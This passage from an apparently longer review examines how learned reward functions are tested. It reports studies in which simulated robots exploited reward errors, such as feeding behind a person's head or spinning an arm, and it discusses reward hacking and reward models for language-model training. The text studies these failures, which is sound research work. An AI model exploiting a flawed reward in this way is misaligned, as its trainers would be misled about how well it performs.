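In earlier experiments with simulated robots, learned rewards ranked test trajectories accurately, but policies trained on those rewards behaved badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural-network reward functions on pairwise comparisons of trajectories and then used them to train policies. They produced the trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and labelled the pairs with the simulator's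 true reward. Their training sets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The table shows the results for the largest training set.

| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
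| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both measures favour moving the spoon toward the mouth while it is in front of the face, where almost all the training trajectories kept it. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

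In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124. These failures therefore came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor training of the policies.

More data raised success on the feeding task from 6% with the smallest data set to 60% with the largest, but it hardly helped with scratching, where success never exceeded about 1%. A simulated running robot was a partial exception. Its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the learned reward was roughly right with at least 7,140 comparisons. Removing irrelevant inputs also greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Both results suggest that a function with fewer ways to be wrong is safer to optimise. Removing inputs didn't help with feeding, however, because the error there involved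 a relevant input.

Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards on different sets of trajectories. For the feeding task, they compared a reward learned from noisy answers with one learned from perfect answers. The noisy version was closer to the true reward on the trajectories used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on trajectories from policy training (0.164 against 0.130). Someone who tested both rewards only on the reward-learning trajectories would have picked the worse one for training.

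### Comparing the learner's own trajectories

An agent that tends to find overrated trajectories during training can also help correct their scores. SVSL-P trains a policy on the current rewards, shows the firefighters pairs of trajectories from that training, and uses their answers to update the rewards. Suppose the current function gives a useless trajectory a return of 8 and a good one a return of 5. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 95% chance that the useless one is better. If a firefighter says the opposite, the loss for that pair is 3.05, compared with 0.05 if the prediction had been right. The update therefore lowers the useless trajectory's score sharply, and the policy moves on to other behaviour, which the firefighters can then compare.

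The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better pairs, because SVSL-P also received far more feedback. With the published settings, 11 firefighters each judge 300 pairs on each of 400 occasions, giving SVSL-P 1.3 million judgements of overall priorities. The algorithm with fixed comparisons had 1,500. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would have to use fewer questions.

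Another test used a simulated car that balances reaching its destination with safety and comfort. Fixed comparisons again did worst, with 77% of test pairs correct and a hypervolume of 0.56, compared with 1.23 for the true rewards. SVSL-P was more accurate than PbMORL (91% against 89%) but had a slightly lower hypervolume (1.20 against 1.22). Even when two algorithms both perform well, the more accurate one doesn't necessarily produce the better set of policies.

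*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the drift in a much simpler experiment. An agent chose a point on a square, and a tiny neural network learned the reward from the first policy's choices. The network ranked pairs of those choices accurately, but its accuracy on new choices fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining the network with more weight on data near the current policy restored its accuracy there. After three such rounds, the policy was close to optimal, while the standard method had stopped improving.

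Some theory also supports comparing the learner's behaviour with a familiar reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a faulty reward function and compares trajectories from the resulting policy with those from a trusted reference policy. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, and the two policies meet certain conditions, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This result suits aggregation functions with a correct grounding better than it suits neural rewards.

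New comparisons may not be enough to correct a neural reward. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time sampling ten trajectories from the latest policy, comparing them with each other and with the old data, and continuing training. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The updates may have been too small to correct the reward, but the result shows that comparing the learner's own trajectories is not guaranteed to fix the problem.

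Choosing better pairs of existing trajectories to compare can also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading patterns in the data. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their algorithm selects the trajectories whose rank would most reduce its uncertainty. In a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with only five runs of each, the statistical evidence is weak.

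### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice of test when they select a reward model for training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train four language models with about one to three billion parameters each. They checked whether more accurate reward models led to larger improvements, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

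Part of the explanation is that the order of poor responses hardly matters in policy gradient training, which makes a response more likely if it scores above the model's current average and generally less likely if it scores below. If the average is 0.6, two responses scoring 0.1 and 0.2 will both become rarer, whichever is really worse. Errors on responses that the model almost never produces also have little effect on training, but a ranking test counts both kinds of error in full.

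Some reward errors even speed up training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the correct rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others, and the model initially produces the mediocre response much more often than the best one. With these rewards, the model first settles on the mediocre response for a long time. With an incorrect reward of −1 for the mediocre response, it moves directly to the best one.

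A proposed "harm-aware" accuracy ignores a misordered pair of responses if the worse one scores below the model's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

Training depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as on their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model tends to produce. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 could rank three responses perfectly and still give the language model very little to learn from. The same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single accuracy figure can identify the best reward model for every language model.

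*R-Align* (2026) reports an experiment in which two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks were each used to train the same eight-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed.

Accuracy is more useful when the language model doesn't change. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted results in best-of-N selection. For training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. A likely reason is that best-of-N selection chooses only among responses the original model already produces, while training can move the model towards responses unlike any in the benchmark.

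### The case for ranking tests

Despite these failures, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) prefer ranking tests in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method learns a weighted sum of features from comparisons of imagined trajectories, for tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin. One insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps. Training any policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding the optimal one is infeasible. They therefore use a ranking test, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on 500 trajectories. They note that a ranking test measures how a function orders all trajectories, while a policy's performance reflects only the trajectories the function ranks highest.

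That second argument is a good one even when training takes little compute. Testing a policy can't reveal an error that matters only when the highway closes. It also can't separate errors in the reward from failures of training. With the largest data set for the running robot, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward correctly scored the better policy higher, but the policy trained on it was still poor.

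Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add the condition that the evaluation trajectories must be numerous and diverse. Their 500 trajectories came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they range from bad to good. But none came from an agent trained to maximise the learned function, so the test would probably have missed a robot that feeds the back of someone's head. For one insulin objective, their method achieved a coefficient of 0.85, against 0.27 for reward functions that a language model wrote directly. If there are no ties, 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 92.5%, only slightly higher than that of the fixed comparisons that produced a hypervolume of 0. The test sets are too different for a direct comparison, but a coefficient of 0.85 is not enough to show that the function is safe to optimise.

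The right test depends on who or what produces the trajectories. A ranking test is the natural choice for a function that will assess other people's plans, compare past trips or support a negotiation, and its pairs should resemble those the function will have to compare. A ranking test also suits a function that picks from a short list, but pairs near the top of the ranking deserve extra attention. A function used to train an agent also needs a policy test, which measures the trained agent's behaviour by the true rewards or by people's judgements.

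When a full policy test is impractical, a partial one may still catch the worst errors. The tester can train one policy on the learned function, even briefly, and pair its trajectories with ordinary good ones in the ranking test. In the feeding task, a few such pairs would have exposed the error, because the learned function scored the policy trained on it far above the one that fed the person.
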